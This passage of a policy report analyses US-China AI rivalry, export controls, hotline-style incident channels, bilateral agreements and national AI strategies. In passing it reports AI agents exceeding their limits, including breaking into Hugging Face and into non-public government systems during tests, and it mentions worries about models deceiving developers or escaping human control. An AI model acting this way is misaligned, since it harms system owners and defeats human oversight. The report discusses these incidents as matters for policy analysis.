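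Nobody can know whether the American institute would have closed under its old name. The British case helps a little, because the Labour government was not hostile to AI safety but renamed its institute anyway. The British institute kept studying how people might lose control of advanced AI, and in July 2025 it launched a fund of about £15 million for alignment research. A security remit can therefore include dangers that don't come from a foreign enemy. The American announcement listed cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and hostile foreign influence, but did not mention loss of control.

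On this evidence, the American remit preserved tests for dangers that a rival or a terrorist could exploit and narrowed the rest. This is roughly what we would expect if the United States saw AI as a contest over relative capability. A test showing that a Chinese model will help with cyberattacks serves both safety and competition, while one showing that an American model deceives its developers serves only safety and may also embarrass the country's leading companies.

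The security remit is also a disadvantage if the aim is an agreement with China. CAISI's duties include assessing the AI systems of America's adversaries, and Beijing could hardly give an unreleased model to such an agency. UN inspectors in Iraq similarly lost credibility once their visits became useful to the CIA. An institute that is openly part of one side's security establishment can test that side's models and the models its rival releases, but the two governments would need someone else to run the neutral data centre.

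## Safety measures that rivals do accept

Governments that care a great deal about their lead still readily adopt some safety measures. They guard their own models against theft, restrict chip sales to a rival and test the rival's models, all of which protect their own position. They also agree to small joint precautions, such as an emergency line between two capitals, that require little of each side and reveal little.

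### Measures that protect a lead

In the expression *p* × *r* − *c*, *p* is usually the chance that the rival complies with a safety measure. A chip restriction doesn't need the rival's compliance, so *p* becomes the chance that the restriction works. Suppose a restriction slows the United States by half a month, because chipmakers lose sales that would have paid for research, and has an even chance of delaying China by six months. The expected gain in the American lead is 0.5 × 6 − 0.5, or 2.5 months. Officials who care only about the lead will support the restriction, and those who fear careless Chinese developers may too, a combination of support that few American safety measures can attract.

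Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent time on those chips in other countries. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to stop this, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster says the department's rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

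The rule could have a large effect. The Business Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely. If all Chinese development ran at half speed for a year, a three-month American lead would grow to nine months. That estimate is probably too high, because other Chinese companies have more chips of their own and the government may grant some licences.

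It is much less clear that the rule makes anyone safer. As long as demand for AI chips exceeds supply, a chip that a Chinese company can't rent will go to somebody else, so the rule mainly changes who trains powerful models. A longer lead would let American developers be more careful, but the rule doesn't require them to be. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, a bitter rival left slightly behind may also gamble on a system it doesn't yet understand.

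Restrictions also encourage China to make its own chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best they can buy under licence, because China was building its own supply. He thought China was probably many years behind. If China catches up, the United States will lose its leverage and know less about how many chips China has. Both countries would need that information for a later agreement to limit training.

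Securing model weights more plausibly reduces absolute risk. A thief who copies the weights gets the whole model for a tiny fraction of what it cost to train, and can then remove its safeguards. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND report by Sella Nevo and colleagues, lists 38 ways to steal weights and describes five levels of protection. The highest level is meant to withstand a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states. Nevo and colleagues judged that developers could not yet reach that level and would probably need help from national security agencies to do so.

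The benefit may be temporary, however, because if a Chinese developer publishes an equally capable model three to eight months later, criminals can download that instead. The delay still gives software companies time to fix flaws. But protecting weights from theft does little to stop a model from causing harm while its owner is running it, as OpenAI's agents did in July when they broke into Hugging Face.

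A country can test a rival's published models without taking time from its own developers, and can use the results to warn a hospital or government office before it installs one. But the tester can't make the rival withdraw the model or recall copies that people have already downloaded. CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 refused none of ten hacking tasks is useful to American officials, but it reduces the danger only if someone acts on it.

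### The damage to trust

Measures such as chip restrictions make sense to a government that expects the worst of its rival, but they also give the rival some reason to do the same. Chinese officials can't easily tell whether Washington restricts chips to prevent accidents or to keep China weak, because the restriction would look the same either way. Jervis described the same problem with weapons that can be used for both attack and defence.

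The timing of events in 2026 probably did not help cooperation on safety. Lim and Kok report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026) that on 8 September three American agencies accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by distillation. China called the accusation groundless. Twelve days later the two governments were discussing AI safety. The remote-access rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) listed the new curbs among the threats to a fragile détente.

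Bessent told CNBC that an understanding on military AI had "nothing to do with competition", but in the same interview he said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. George Chen of the Asia Group, a consultancy, told Lim and Kok that China sees America's "zero sum" mindset as the main problem.

The meetings still went ahead, so their schedule gives little evidence of lost trust. Any loss of trust would matter more in an emergency, when one government has to decide whether to believe the other.

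### Two quiet agreements

During the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, one long letter from Khrushchev took nearly 12 hours to reach Washington in readable English. In June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to install a direct link, now known as the hotline. It carried typed messages instead of speech, to reduce misunderstandings and give each leader time to think. Each side encoded its messages with a commercial machine and tapes of random characters, so neither had to reveal its own secret codes.

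The hotline proved useful in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. After Israeli forces attacked the *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship, President Johnson sent aircraft from carriers in the Mediterranean towards it. He used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, why he had sent them, so that Moscow would not think the United States was joining the war.

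The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 addressed another way a war could start by accident. American and Soviet warships had been shadowing each other at close range, sometimes colliding, and crews had aimed guns at passing ships. The agreement required commanders to keep clear of the other side's formations, signal their intentions, and not simulate attacks. It set no minimum distance and did not cover submerged submarines, which both navies wanted to keep hidden.

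The 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement needed no inspectors, because an officer on the bridge could see whether the other ship was following the rules. Officers from the two navies met each year to review complaints, and kept meeting after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan had stopped much other diplomacy. By a common count, serious incidents fell from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 by the mid-1970s, though better relations in those years may account for part of the fall.

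Both agreements helped the two superpowers about equally, so neither could object, in Grieco's terms, that the other gained more. Neither had to trust the other much, or believe that the arms race was a mistake, to accept them.

### Locks on warheads

Rivals have sometimes gone further and helped each other adopt safety measures. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered permissive action links for American nuclear weapons in Europe. These locks stop anyone from arming a warhead without the right code. The United States wanted Soviet warheads to have similar protection, since a Soviet officer acting without orders could have killed millions of Americans. That December John McNaughton, a senior Pentagon official, described the idea in a public speech, partly for a Soviet audience.

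Thirty years later the United States was less willing to share the locks, even with countries that threatened it less. In the early 1990s it declined to share the lock technology with China. After the attacks of September 2001 it spent about $100 million helping Pakistan protect its nuclear arsenal, providing items such as detectors and training, but not the locks. American officials feared that Pakistan would learn too much about American warheads from the locks. Pakistani officials suspected that any American device might contain a secret switch to disable the weapon.

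In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), Jeffrey Ding attributes this pattern to the technology's complexity. A government can convey a simple idea in a speech, but a modern warhead lock is part of the warhead's design, so engineers who help fit one have to discuss that design. This takes a good deal of trust, which American and Russian weapons laboratories developed in the 1990s while working together on the safety and security of Russia's arsenal.

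His account helps explain why the United States was no more willing to help Pakistan in 2002 than the Soviet Union in 1962, even though it was less hostile to Pakistan. But other explanations also fit. American lawyers worried that helping Pakistan with its warheads would breach the non-proliferation treaty, and after the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, few American politicians wanted to be seen helping China's army.

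Governments can share some AI safety knowledge without revealing secrets. For example, one government can advise another to test models for the ability to design pathogens. But helping the other's engineers repair an unsafe model would probably require access to its weights or training methods.

### What the United States and China have agreed on AI

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement. In Lima that November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

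The Lima statement required almost no concessions from the United States or China. The United States had already made the same commitment on its own in 2022, and neither country is known to have wanted a machine to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The statement also gave neither side a way to verify the other's compliance. It was still notable because China had suspended arms control talks four months earlier, in July 2024, over American weapons sales to Taiwan.

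Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 produced less on AI than on trade. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) opens with an agreement to build a relationship of "strategic stability". Reports differ on what the two sides agreed about AI. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that they agreed to a new round of intergovernmental talks. Lim and Kok write that the leaders discussed a dialogue but did not formalise it, and Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, notes that nobody signed anything. The leaders most likely reached a spoken understanding and left the details for later.

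Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng met in New York on 20 September. Bessent told reporters that the dialogue now existed and that the United States had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), has one sentence on AI, which reports only that the two teams discussed it. On 24 September, as Xi began his state visit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).

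By the end of the visit, the two governments had nevertheless agreed to establish a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a bilateral channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are short and nearly identical. Neither limits what a developer may build or requires either side to test anything. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", as Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

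On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted to discuss how to keep human judgment in command. China's public summary of the September agreement did not list either subject.

Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, contains one sentence on AI. In it, Xi said that the two countries should communicate more to guard against AI's risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". Bessent gave a more definite account the next day, saying the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in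 major military actions.

| | American statements | Chinese statements |
|---|---|---|
| **Name of the dialogue** | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| **Next exchange, as of September** | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| **Incident channel** | Agreed, for "SI incidents" | Agreed, for "AI incidents" |
| **Sharing methods of testing before release** | Expected, according to Bessent | Not in the public summary |
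| **Humans in military decisions** | Agreed, according to Bessent | Xi said AI should stay under human control, without mentioning weapons |

The military understanding could be an advance on the Lima statement, since it would cover conventional attacks as well as nuclear ones. But Bessent's words leave its scope unclear, because "any military decisions" covers far more than "major military actions". A ship's defences may have only seconds to shoot down a missile, so few navies would wait for a human to approve each shot. Neither side has explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

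It is also unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. On 8 October the Chinese foreign ministry would not say when the first meeting would be or whether senior officials would attend, according to 华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the governments still had not announced a date by 17 November. Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting does not mention a round, and on 24 November a picture caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the round as scheduled for that month. Officials may have met in Shenzhen without publicity, or the leaders' conversation may have replaced the round. Neither government had publicly confirmed a separate meeting by early December.

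### An alarm without a threshold

The September texts do not define "incident". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that they also do not specify what each side would tell the other. EconoTimes adds that nobody has said who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert.

The United States and the Soviet Union took eight years to settle a similar question. They installed the hotline in 1963 but did not agree until 1971 to notify each other immediately of any unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk a war. Reportable AI incidents are harder to recognise than a nuclear explosion. During an internal exercise in June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service, and in July the company's agents attacked Hugging Face. The models exceeded their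 limits in both cases, but neither case clearly threatened Chinese national security, which might be the test under the American proposal.

Chinese commentators want a broader duty to report. In October, 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, suggested topics for the next round of talks. Its *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* proposes common grades of risk, a shared definition of a serious loss of control, and rules on which incidents to report, how quickly, and what happens to a side that fails to report them. A participant on the Chinese side told the account that there had not been enough time in September to discuss specifics. The proposed rules would make voluntary reporting mandatory, which the United States may resist.

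A working channel between governments could prevent a dangerous mistake. If an American model broke into a Chinese power company during a test, Chinese officials would see an attack coming from American servers. Christopher LaRoche, cited by EconoTimes, warns that a government could misread a technical event in this way. A message within an hour could explain that the model had acted without orders and that its developer was shutting it down.

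China would still have to believe an American message that a model had carried out an attack without orders. In 1967, Soviet ships in the Mediterranean could observe American movements for themselves. Chinese officials would find it harder to check the American claim, and a government that had ordered the attack could send the same message. The channel is cheap to install, but using it well might require the United States to share the model's logs. These might settle the matter, but they could also reveal what an unreleased American system can do.

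A hotline call may also go unanswered. Lim and Kok recall that in 1999 American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary just after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. American and Soviet operators tested their hotline every hour, so each side knew someone was at the other end. Naming a staffed office in each capital and testing the line daily would cost very little and reveal nothing.

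### Research that rivals could share

Talks can also appeal to officials who care mostly about which country leads in AI. Chow reports that Jeannette Chu, a former American export control attaché in Beijing, told an audience in July that dialogue shows the United States where China is going with AI and where it has succeeded or failed. She added that without dialogue, Americans could not understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". This is a good argument for persuading hawks in Washington to attend, but it also gives Chinese delegates who read it a reason to say as little as possible.

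American and Chinese researchers have kept discussing AI despite the rivalry between their countries. *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (China Focus, 2026) describes a dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University that began in 2019 and has held 12 rounds. Private foundations pay for it, so it hasn't depended on either government's willingness to talk. It produced a glossary with parallel American and Chinese definitions of AI terms, last updated in January 2026. In 2024, American and Chinese researchers at another series of meetings agreed on five red lines for AI, including that systems should not copy themselves autonomously.

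Ben Bucknall and colleagues (2025) ask which research such scientists can safely share, in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* They consider whether joint work would advance dangerous capabilities in general, help the rival more than oneself, expose sensitive information, or give the rival an opening to do harm, for example by planting a flaw in shared software. They conclude that methods of verification and shared protocols may be suitable. Much other safety research carries more risk. These questions give roughly the following answers for four kinds of work:

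| Kind of work | What rivals could share | What might leak |
|---|---|---|
| **Verification methods** | Ways to check a claim about a model without seeing the model | Weak points that a cheat could exploit |
| **Protocols** | When to test, how to record results, how to report an incident | Very little |
| **Tests for dangerous abilities** | General methods and standards of evidence | Questions about weapons, and what each side's models can do |
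| **Training models to follow instructions** | Results that are already public | Techniques that also make models more useful, including to armed forces |

Verification equipment is especially suitable for joint development because both sides need to trust it, and each is more likely to trust a design that its own engineers have examined and tried to defeat. Working together also lets each side look for the kind of hidden switches Pakistan feared. The results could later allow inspections that expose fewer secrets, which would remove one of the main obstacles to larger agreements.

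Bessent's plan to exchange testing practices falls between two rows of the table. American and Chinese experts could agree that developers should test a model before using it internally, and on how long a test should last, without sharing test questions about nerve agents. Comparing results would be much more sensitive. Gilad Abiri, writing in Caixin, thinks the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Agreeing on such procedures should reveal little, but it would impose duties on companies whose governments want them to win.

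### Stepping stones or substitutes

Supporters of small steps expect them to lead to larger ones. Chen told Lim and Kok that "the substance will come only after mutual trust is built", and some of the analysts in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) thought modest measures could lead to deeper cooperation. Cold War history seems at first to support them. In 1963, the partial test ban followed the hotline by less than two months, and in 1972, the superpowers signed the Interim Agreement on missiles the day after the Incidents at Sea Agreement.

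Those dates are too close together for one agreement to have built the trust behind the next. The small and large steps probably had the same cause. The Cuban crisis had frightened both governments into wanting several agreements at once, and by 1972 both were pursuing détente on many issues.

The opposing view is that small steps replace larger ones. Leaders need something to announce at a summit, and a leader who can announce a hotline feels less pressure to accept a limit. Something like this happened after the test ban of 1963. Fallout had alarmed the public, and once the tests moved underground, much of the pressure for a complete ban disappeared. Bessent called the understanding on military AI one of the main achievements of Trump's trip, although it does not affect how companies develop models.

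However, a small step can only replace a larger one that was achievable. The United States and China were not close to a pause or to mutual inspections in 2026. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore whom Lim and Kok interviewed, thought the alert system was easily achievable but that "little will change" in the competition itself. This suggests the September agreement did not displace a larger one with China. It might do more harm in the United States if politicians there used it as a reason not to pass a testing law, though there is little sign of that so far.

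Small steps have helped later agreements most when they created something those agreements could use. In September 1987 the superpowers agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, offices in Washington and Moscow that exchanged messages around the clock, mainly to prevent accidents. They signed the INF Treaty that December and used the same centres to send the notifications it required.

By that standard, the statements about human control are the weakest of the American and Chinese agreements, because they created no office, method or definition. The incident channel could become much more valuable if the two governments staff it and agree on what to report. The research exchanges have produced a shared glossary, but China Focus notes that there is no mechanism for bringing its definitions into the work of the American standards agency. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December,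 where they could settle some of these details without reducing either country's relative capability.

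## What national AI strategies contain

The agreements between Washington and Beijing require little of either side, so most of what the two governments have promised about AI safety is in documents each wrote alone. Such documents can be compared on four points: what aim the government states, whether it names or implies a rival, which safety measures it adopts, and which of the three central measures (an alignment tax, a pause or an evaluation commitment) it leaves out.

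Three days after he returned to office, President Trump set the American aim in an executive order, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The order called for an AI Action Plan, which appeared that July. Another order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), followed in June 2026, and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence that September. China published two documents about a month apart in 2025: the Global AI Governance Action Plan for foreign readers and the AI Plus policy for its own officials and companies. The European Union (EU) published its AI Continent Action Plan in April 2025, two months after the first parts of its AI Act took effect. Britain published its AI Opportunities Action Plan in January 2025.

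| Document | Stated aim | Rival | Safety measures | Central measures missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **US order, January 2025** | "Global AI dominance" | None named | None | All three |
| **US AI Action Plan, July 2025** | Winning a race for global dominance | China | Research on controlling models; tests of American and Chinese models; screening of DNA orders | Alignment tax, pause |
| **US order, June 2026** | Innovation and security, with "global AI dominance" | Unnamed "adversaries" | Classified tests of hacking ability; voluntary early access for the government | Alignment tax, pause |
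| **White House Accord, September 2026** | Company controls over the most advanced models | None in its four commitments | Internal monitoring, outside audits, board oversight | Pause |
| **China's Global AI Governance Action Plan, July 2025** | International cooperation and wider access to AI | Implied | Proposals for shared risk tests and graded rules | Pause; the rest are proposals |
| **China's AI Plus policy, August 2025** | AI throughout the economy | None named | Risk monitoring and emergency response | Pause; no specific test |
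| **EU AI Continent Action Plan, with the AI Act** | Leadership in trustworthy AI | Competitors, but no adversary | Legal duty to test the most powerful models and reduce their risks | Pause |
| **UK AI Opportunities Action Plan, January 2025** | To be an "AI maker", not an "AI taker" | The United States and China, as countries ahead | Support for the national testing institute | Alignment tax, pause |

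No government in the table promises a pause or a ceiling on capability, alone or with others. Most rows include some form of testing, which is unsurprising because a country that requires testing loses far less ground to rivals than one that pauses. The documents differ most on whether developers may refuse testing, which Europe does not allow. China's two documents do not require testing, but separate Chinese rules have required security assessments of public AI services since 2023.

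### How far to trust a strategy document

A strategy has several audiences. In the United States, its drafters have to please companies that want fewer rules, members of Congress who fear China, and allies who might buy American systems, and officials in Beijing read it too. Race language can help win support for a safety measure from people who would otherwise oppose it. The June 2026 order opens with a refusal to "stifle" innovation with burdensome regulation, then sets up government testing. A week earlier, David Sacks had written that unnecessary regulation was the biggest threat to American innovation, according to CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster. An official who wanted the tests and needed Sacks's support might well have drafted the order this way.

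Governments also do less than they write, and sometimes more. At Seoul in 2024, ministers promised to work towards shared risk thresholds, but they never produced them. The January 2025 order contains no safety measures, yet American testers kept examining new models that year. Some of what governments do is also not public. The June 2026 order gave agencies 60 days to design a testing framework with developers. In September, a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wrote to Trump asking him to publish the framework, because the government was keeping the process confidential.

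Four governments are too few to show that race language causes weak safety rules. Of the four, only the United States writes about dominance, and only the United States and Britain have no national law requiring tests of the most powerful models. Even if the language had no effect, there would be a 50 percent chance that the one government using it was in that pair. Changes within one country over time are more informative, and the American documents show several such changes.

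### The United States before the accord

Donald Trump's January 2025 order makes it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, competitiveness and national security. It names no rival, though dominance implies one. The word "safe" appears only where it cites the title of Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump had already revoked. The 2025 order requires officials to review all government actions taken under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind any that stand in the way of dominance. It frames AI almost entirely in terms of relative capability, since it never requires officials to consider how much harm a measure prevents.

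The Action Plan is titled *Winning the Race*. *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025), a summary by the law firm Skadden, lists "constant vigilance against foreign adversaries" among the plan's principles, with export controls and security screening among the tools. The plan also includes more safety measures than its title suggests. It acknowledges that engineers often can't explain why a model produced a particular answer, and would have DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, lead work on interpreting and controlling models. Institutions that take federal research money would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen their orders and customers. CAISI would test American models for national security risks in partnership with their developers, and would test Chinese models as well.

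None of these measures would slow an American developer much. The government pays for the research, biology laboratories pay for the DNA screening, and the tests depend on the developer's cooperation. Under one of the plan's competitive measures, officials would explore chips that can confirm their own location, to catch smugglers. Inspectors could use the same feature to help count a country's chips under a later treaty.

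The White House's December 2025 order against state AI laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, widened the ambition to "dominance across many domains". The June 2026 order returned to "global AI dominance", a phrase used once, and added that advanced AI raises new national security considerations. It doesn't contain the word "safety". It directs agencies to build a classified benchmark of how well models can hack, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A model that could help design a pathogen, or that deceived its developers, would not meet this definition unless it was also good at hacking.

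A developer may then give the government up to 30 days with a covered model before it goes to other trusted partners. Some industry officials had pushed for 14 days, according to BGR Group (2026), a lobbying firm. Thirty days is about a third of the newest estimate of the American lead, and 14 days is about 15 percent. The wait should shorten the lead by less than that, because it comes before even a limited release, when a careful developer would still be running its own tests. Fortune reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order, so they presumably didn't expect it to harm them much.

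The aim remained dominance, while the safety content grew from nothing to a voluntary test. The statements of purpose did not reflect this change.

### How auditors joined the race

The accord covers more than the June order but is no more binding. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, now part of SpaceX, signed it on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. First, each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, watches for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and ensures the models don't break into other systems. Second, an internal team checks that the monitoring works and that problems get fixed. Third, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls. Fourth, an independent committee of the board receives reports from the other three.

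Listed American companies have handled their accounts in a similar way since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, with internal controls, outside auditors and a committee of independent directors. However, their auditors check the accounts against public rules that the companies didn't write. The six companies agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027, so an auditor could be hired a month before there are standards to audit against. By the end of December the companies must also form the internal team and announce a timetable for technical controls. The board commitment has the weakest wording, since each company "will aim to" have its committee meet by the end of January, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.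 There is also no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

In the table's terms, the accord is a partial evaluation commitment, because the auditor judges the company's controls but does not decide whether a model is safe enough to release. It is also a small promise to pay an alignment tax, since monitoring a model throughout training takes staff and computing power. The accord's name is a poor guide to its scope, since on the day of the signing Trump told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" wherever they had written "artificial intelligence". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found that some agencies still don't follow that instruction.

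Outside audits seem at odds with what the president had said two weeks earlier, that he wanted to keep the American lead and that the predicted harms wouldn't happen. The obvious explanation is the summer's incidents, in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got into outside systems during tests. The accord's clause about breaking into other systems closely matches what they did. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) calls the accord Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. An American model that hacks an American company does harm regardless of which country leads in AI, and a government can't blame China for it.

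Concern about the lead probably helps explain why the government chose audits over a licensing law, which would also have answered the incidents that prompted it to act in September. Audits need not delay a laboratory's next model, so the country loses almost no relative position even though China does nothing in return. Because the main American developers signed together, none of them has to fear that a careful domestic rival will become less careful. An auditor hired by the company also exposes no secrets to a foreign government. Trump was less receptive to a joint approach with China. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported his refusal together with the accord.

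Domestic politics could have produced the same design. The companies preferred policing themselves to being licensed, and the accord was signed five weeks before the midterm elections. The White House's draft for a national AI law would create no new regulator either, according to a machine-written summary of the *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) in AGORA, a database of AI rules. Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility", as if the matter were closed, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the accord only "a start". The accord's text is compatible with both views, since it says that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense.

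IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* (2026) relays a report that identifies a weakness in the US strategy: Washington increasingly depends on private firms to assess and control the systems on which its primacy rests. If a company misjudges its own model, the government could lose both safety and its lead. On 4 December Trump came close to the absolute-risk framing when he said that the technology "might be too super" and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that", but he proposed no measure to address the risk.

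### China regulates while it competes

China released its Global AI Governance Action Plan at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, three days after the American plan. It focuses on cooperation, the United Nations and help for poorer countries, rather than on winning, as the American plan does. The Chinese plan names no rival, but Premier Li Qiang warned at the same conference that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies, an apparent reference to American restrictions on chip sales. The plan proposes joint risk assessment, shared testing and rules graded by level of danger, but it doesn't offer foreign testers access to unreleased Chinese models.

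The AI Plus policy, which the State Council issued the following month, gives a better idea of what Beijing wants from AI. It sets targets of more than 70 percent adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. A government with such targets has good reason to fear a public failure that puts users off. The policy accordingly mentions opaque models, invented answers and discrimination as risks, and calls for monitoring and emergency response, but it does not suggest that China would hold back a more capable model.

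China's domestic rules go into far more detail than either strategy. A 2024 technical standard sets out how companies that offer generative AI to the public should prepare for the security assessment. They need a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 percent of a separate set it should answer. Chinese regulators apparently worried about overcautious models too, since the second limit caps the loss of useful answers, which is one part of the alignment tax.

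These rules show that a government can compete hard and still impose burdens on its own developers. They are weaker evidence that it will do so for safety. Many of the 31 risks concern political content, discrimination or other people's rights, and a ruling party has its own reasons to police what chatbots write about it. CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 refused none of ten hacking tasks suggests that Chinese developers feel much less pressure to address dangers such as hacking.

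In November 2026 official Chinese statements came closer to addressing those dangers. On 3 November the country's economic planning agency said China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering an AI system's whole life, the Chinese outlet ifeng reported. The State Council had listed a draft AI law in its work plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it out of the 2025 plan, so the announcement revives an old project. Later that month *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on the practical difficulties of governing AI globally. The essay warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear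 in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

*Qiushi* tells party officials what they may take seriously, so before the essay appeared, a cadre who worried about losing control of AI had less political protection for saying so. In the terms of the race models, the essay suggests that *C*, the perceived cost of catastrophe, may be rising in Beijing. But the essay is not binding, and its warning that no country can manage AI alone may also be meant to support global governance, which China favours and the United States rejects. The coming legislation will be better evidence of Beijing's concern, particularly if it requires developers to test for loss of control as well as forbidden content.

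### Europe: a strict law and a fear of falling behind

The EU and Britain both write about AI as a race, though neither has an adversary in it. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said at the Paris summit in February 2025 that Europe had not come too late and that the race was far from over. The AI Continent Action Plan, which followed in April, proposes up to five "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced AI chips, and promises to help companies with the AI Act's paperwork.

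The AI Act places the strictest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes for any model that took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train. Their developers must evaluate them, try to break their safeguards, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the weights. Failing to do so can bring a fine of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a voluntary way to comply. The Code's first stated objectives are to improve the working of the European market and to promote the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI, so even the strictest text in the comparison has a partly commercial justification.

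The code also contains the closest thing to a pause in any of these documents. A company that signs it may continue developing or selling a model only if it has judged the systemic risks acceptable. Each company makes that judgment itself, regardless of what its rivals do, so any halt would be unilateral and conditional.

In the race models, the state that is behind resists restraint the most. Europe is well behind but has the toughest law, probably because the law also binds the foreign companies that are ahead. An American developer that sells in Europe has the same duties as Mistral, the leading French developer, so the law gives neither an advantage over the other. But a foreign company can release a model elsewhere first, leaving European users and businesses to wait. In 2024, Meta held back a version of its Llama model from Europe, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment.

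Competitive pressure has affected the timetable of the EU's AI Act. In 2026 European legislators agreed to postpone its rules for high-risk uses. They gave unfinished technical standards as one reason, and the Commission had presented the proposal as part of a drive to make European companies more competitive.

| Date | What applies under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| **February 2025** | Bans on a few uses, such as social scoring |
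| **August 2025** | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| **August 2026** | The Commission can fine developers that breach those duties |
| **December 2027** (originally August 2026) | Rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit |
| **August 2028** (originally August 2027) | Rules for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices |

The dates for the duties on the most powerful models did not change. These duties apply to a handful of mostly American companies, while the postponed rules would have applied to thousands of European employers, banks and manufacturers. A government worried about its own firms' competitiveness would first delay the rules that apply to those firms. The delay is a real loss of protection for anyone turned away by a badly tested hiring system, but it has little effect on the dangers at issue in the debate over pauses.

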